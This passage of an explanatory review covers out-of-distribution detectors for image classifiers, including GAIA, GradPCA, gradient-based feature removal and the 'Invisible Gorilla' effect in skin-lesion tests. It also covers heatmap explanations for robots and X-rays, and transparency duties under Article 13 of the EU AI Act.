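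Seleznova and colleagues explain the reversal by dividing detectors into two groups. GAIA relies on abnormal behaviour inside the network, which general-purpose features may suppress. Distance methods depend on familiar inputs forming a regular pattern, and general-purpose features make that pattern clearer. The explanation is plausible, but the networks also differed in design, so pretraining may not be the only cause. A hospital would have to test GAIA on its own classifier before relying on it.

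Their own detector, GradPCA, uses gradients in a way that includes a comparison with the training data. It averages the parameter gradients of the training examples in each class and finds the main directions in which these averages differ. For a new input, it subtracts the overall average from the gradient and calculates how much of the remainder, $\bar g$, lies in those directions:

$$s(x) = \frac{\|P\bar g(x)\|}{\|\bar g(x)\|}$$

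Here $P$ projects onto the main directions. If these are the first two of three coordinates, a gradient of (3, 0, 4) projects to (3, 0, 0), so its score is 3/5, or 0.6. Familiar inputs should score close to 1. On the pretrained CIFAR-100 network, GradPCA's FPR95 was 27.9%.

Seleznova and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, an input is OOD if its gradient has any component outside the space that familiar gradients span. But an OOD input may have a gradient entirely inside that space. In practice, the developer has to estimate the space from a limited sample.

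*Gradient Short-Circuit* (Gu, Qiao and Li, 2025) uses gradients to choose which features to remove. The method sets to zero the 5% of features to which the predicted class's score is most sensitive, estimates the new class scores and computes the energy score from them. Gu, Qiao and Li reason that a model's confidence on an OOD image often depends on a few features that happen to match the class.

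Suppose two images each have 20 features and score 10 for "dog". In the familiar image, every feature contributes 0.5. In the OOD image, the most sensitive feature contributes 8 and the others contribute 2 in total. Removing the most sensitive feature from each image reduces the familiar image's score to 9.5 and the OOD image's score to 2. In the experiments, the method had an FPR95 of 7.9% on CIFAR-10 and 23.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 17.4% and 41.5% for nearest neighbours.

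GAIA is hard to rank against the newest detectors. OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark, separates OOD images that resemble the training data (near-OOD) from those that differ greatly (far-OOD). *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) compares its method with 22 others on this benchmark, including GradNorm but not GAIA.

Simple methods also perform well on near-OOD images in the OpenOOD results for CIFAR-100. *RankOOD* (2025) reports an AUROC of 80.3% for softmax confidence on these images and only 58.7% for the Mahalanobis method. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports 80.2% for nearest neighbours and 79.7% for the better version of its own detector, which varies the network's parameters slightly and tracks how the outputs change. On far-OOD images, the detector's other version did best, with 86.2% against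 82.4% for nearest neighbours.

### Unfamiliar objects that detectors miss

Anthony and colleagues found that when an unfamiliar object is hard to detect, detectors are often better at flagging it if it looks like the part of the image that matters for the classifier's task. This is surprising because one would expect an object to be easier to detect the less it resembles anything in the training data. They named this pattern the Invisible Gorilla effect, after an experiment in which people counting basketball passes between players in white often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

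They tested 40 detectors, including ensembles, on seven benchmarks. For the main experiments, they trained classifiers to tell malignant from benign skin lesions, using only photographs without ink, rulers or colour charts. They then tested whether detectors flagged photographs with ink or a colour chart. The lesions are reddish-brown, so the researchers counted red ink as similar to them and green, purple and black ink as dissimilar. Red, orange and yellow charts were similar, and the other charts were dissimilar. The table gives the AUROC for one type of network:

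| Detector | Similar ink | Dissimilar ink | Similar chart | Dissimilar chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 69.8% | 68.7% | 57.5% | 55.4% |
| Ensemble of five | 73.1% | 72.4% | 61.2% | 59.2% |
| Nearest neighbours | 85.7% | 70.1% | 91.3% | 90.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 77.0% | 63.6% | 96.7% | 95.4% |
| GradNorm | 75.6% | 72.4% | 75.1% | 71.4% |
| GAIA-A | 68.9% | 65.6% | 50.6% | 47.7% |

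The Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour detectors lost 13 to 16 points when the ink was a dissimilar colour. Softmax confidence and the ensemble changed little, but neither detected ink of either colour especially well. Missing the ink mattered because the classifier's accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points on photographs with purple ink and 9 on those with black ink.

GAIA-A performed close to chance on the colour charts. On a vision transformer, its AUROC was below 40% for both ink and charts, so it tended to rate the OOD photographs as more familiar than ordinary ones. *GAIA* had warned of poor results on transformers, but GAIA-A was also below 50% on VGG16, a convolutional network.

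The comparison is somewhat unfair to GAIA. Anthony and colleagues reported each detector's best setting for each kind of object. They tried 330 settings for nearest neighbours and 66 for Mahalanobis, but GAIA-A has only one. They also didn't test GAIA-Z.

Only 22 photographs had red ink alone, so differences between the photographs could have affected the result. To rule this out, the researchers digitally recoloured the colour charts, and most detectors were again better at flagging the similar colours. They also added small squares of varying brightness to chest X-rays and tested detectors on a classifier for enlarged hearts, which appear as bright areas. The Mahalanobis detector was better at flagging bright squares. When they trained new classifiers on X-rays with artificially darkened hearts, the detector became better at flagging dark squares.

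This may be because the Mahalanobis distance gives little weight to directions in which the training features already vary widely. Anthony and colleagues found that differences in ink colour tended to lie in such directions, so a large change in colour may add little to the distance. Removing the five directions most sensitive to colour narrowed the gap for several detectors, but the researchers needed examples of OOD objects in both similar and dissimilar colours to find those directions. Varying the colours during training had inconsistent effects.

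A child's proportions differ from an adult's across the whole X-ray, whereas these experiments tested only local objects. The experiments still show that a detector validated on one kind of unfamiliar object may miss another, even when the two differ only in colour.

### Combining a detector with an explanation

A detector's score doesn't show which part of the image is unfamiliar. For robots that navigate by camera, *InFeR* (Wang, Loo and Hsu, 2025) applies Grad-CAM to an out-of-distribution (OOD) score instead of a class score, so the heatmap highlights the regions that contributed to the OOD score.

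To obtain the score, they retrain the robot's network so that it summarises each image as a set of bell curves, each with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. Training keeps these close to the standard bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For a new image, the score adds up how far each curve departs from the standard one:

$$\tfrac12\big(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\big)$$

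With $\sigma = 1$, a mean of 0.5 adds 0.125 to the score and a mean of 3 adds 4.5. Wang and colleagues set the warning threshold using familiar journeys they had held back from training.

If the score exceeds the threshold, the robot uses the heatmap to choose how to recover. It turns left if the highlighted region is on the right, and right if it is on the left. Otherwise, it retraces its steps, and after several failed attempts it asks a human for help. In the researchers' examples, the heatmaps correctly highlighted a person's leg and a door, although chairs and tables also caused one version of the system to raise a warning too early. With this method, a robot completed a difficult 300-metre route without human intervention.

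A hospital could apply the same idea to X-rays, but the choice of score would matter. The gradient of the energy score is an average of the class gradients, weighted by the class probabilities:

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial A} = \sum_c p_c\, \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A}$$

If a softmax classifier gives pneumonia a probability of 93%, the energy score's heatmap will usually be close to the ordinary pneumonia heatmap. Reversing the heatmap's sign to show what lowers the energy would mostly highlight evidence against pneumonia. A score that compares the input with the training features, such as the Mahalanobis distance, is more likely to add new information. The software should also draw the map only when the detector raises a warning, because rescaling makes part of the map fully bright even when the image is very familiar.

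Another option is to show the doctor the nearest training examples, which a nearest-neighbour detector has to find anyway. For the four-year-old's X-ray, the doctor might see five adult chests. That would be informative even if the network had not learned to represent age and so placed the child close to those adults. It wouldn't prove that the training set contained no children, since the network might have placed this child closer to adults with similar symptoms. Displaying each patient's age would make the comparison easier, although showing training images raises privacy problems. Similar cases were one of the two kinds of explanation that reduced over-reliance in Ud Din and colleagues' survey.

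A hospital can also run the detector first and show a prediction and heatmap only for the images that pass, so that a convincing heatmap can't lead anyone to discount a warning. At an FPR95 of 50%, however, the hospital with 100 children would show predictions and heatmaps for 50 of them and withhold them for 495 adults. If patient records include age, a rule that rejects everyone under 18 would work much better. Detectors are more useful for differences missing from the records, such as ink on the skin.

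### Reporting extrapolation to the user

Yousefzadeh and Cao propose that every decision come with a statement of whether the model extrapolated, in the convex-hull sense, and in which features. For the 59-year-old man with HIV in their data, the statement could include his very low kidney filtration rate. A doctor could then judge whether the model's prediction still made sense.

The hull test is poorly suited to images, and a list of pixels would not help the doctor. A statement for an X-ray would need a different measure, such as the X-ray's distance to the nearest training examples, along with the usual range of that distance for familiar patients.

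Yousefzadeh and Cao suggested adding the requirement to Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers the transparency of high-risk systems. The final Act, adopted in 2024, does not include it. The Act originally scheduled most duties for high-risk systems to start in August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices to start in August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

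Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy and any known circumstances that may affect it. Where appropriate, they must also describe its performance for particular groups and give relevant information about the training data. A hospital could learn from the instructions that an X-ray system was trained only on adults' X-rays, but Article 13 does not require the system to flag the four-year-old's X-ray when the doctor submits it.
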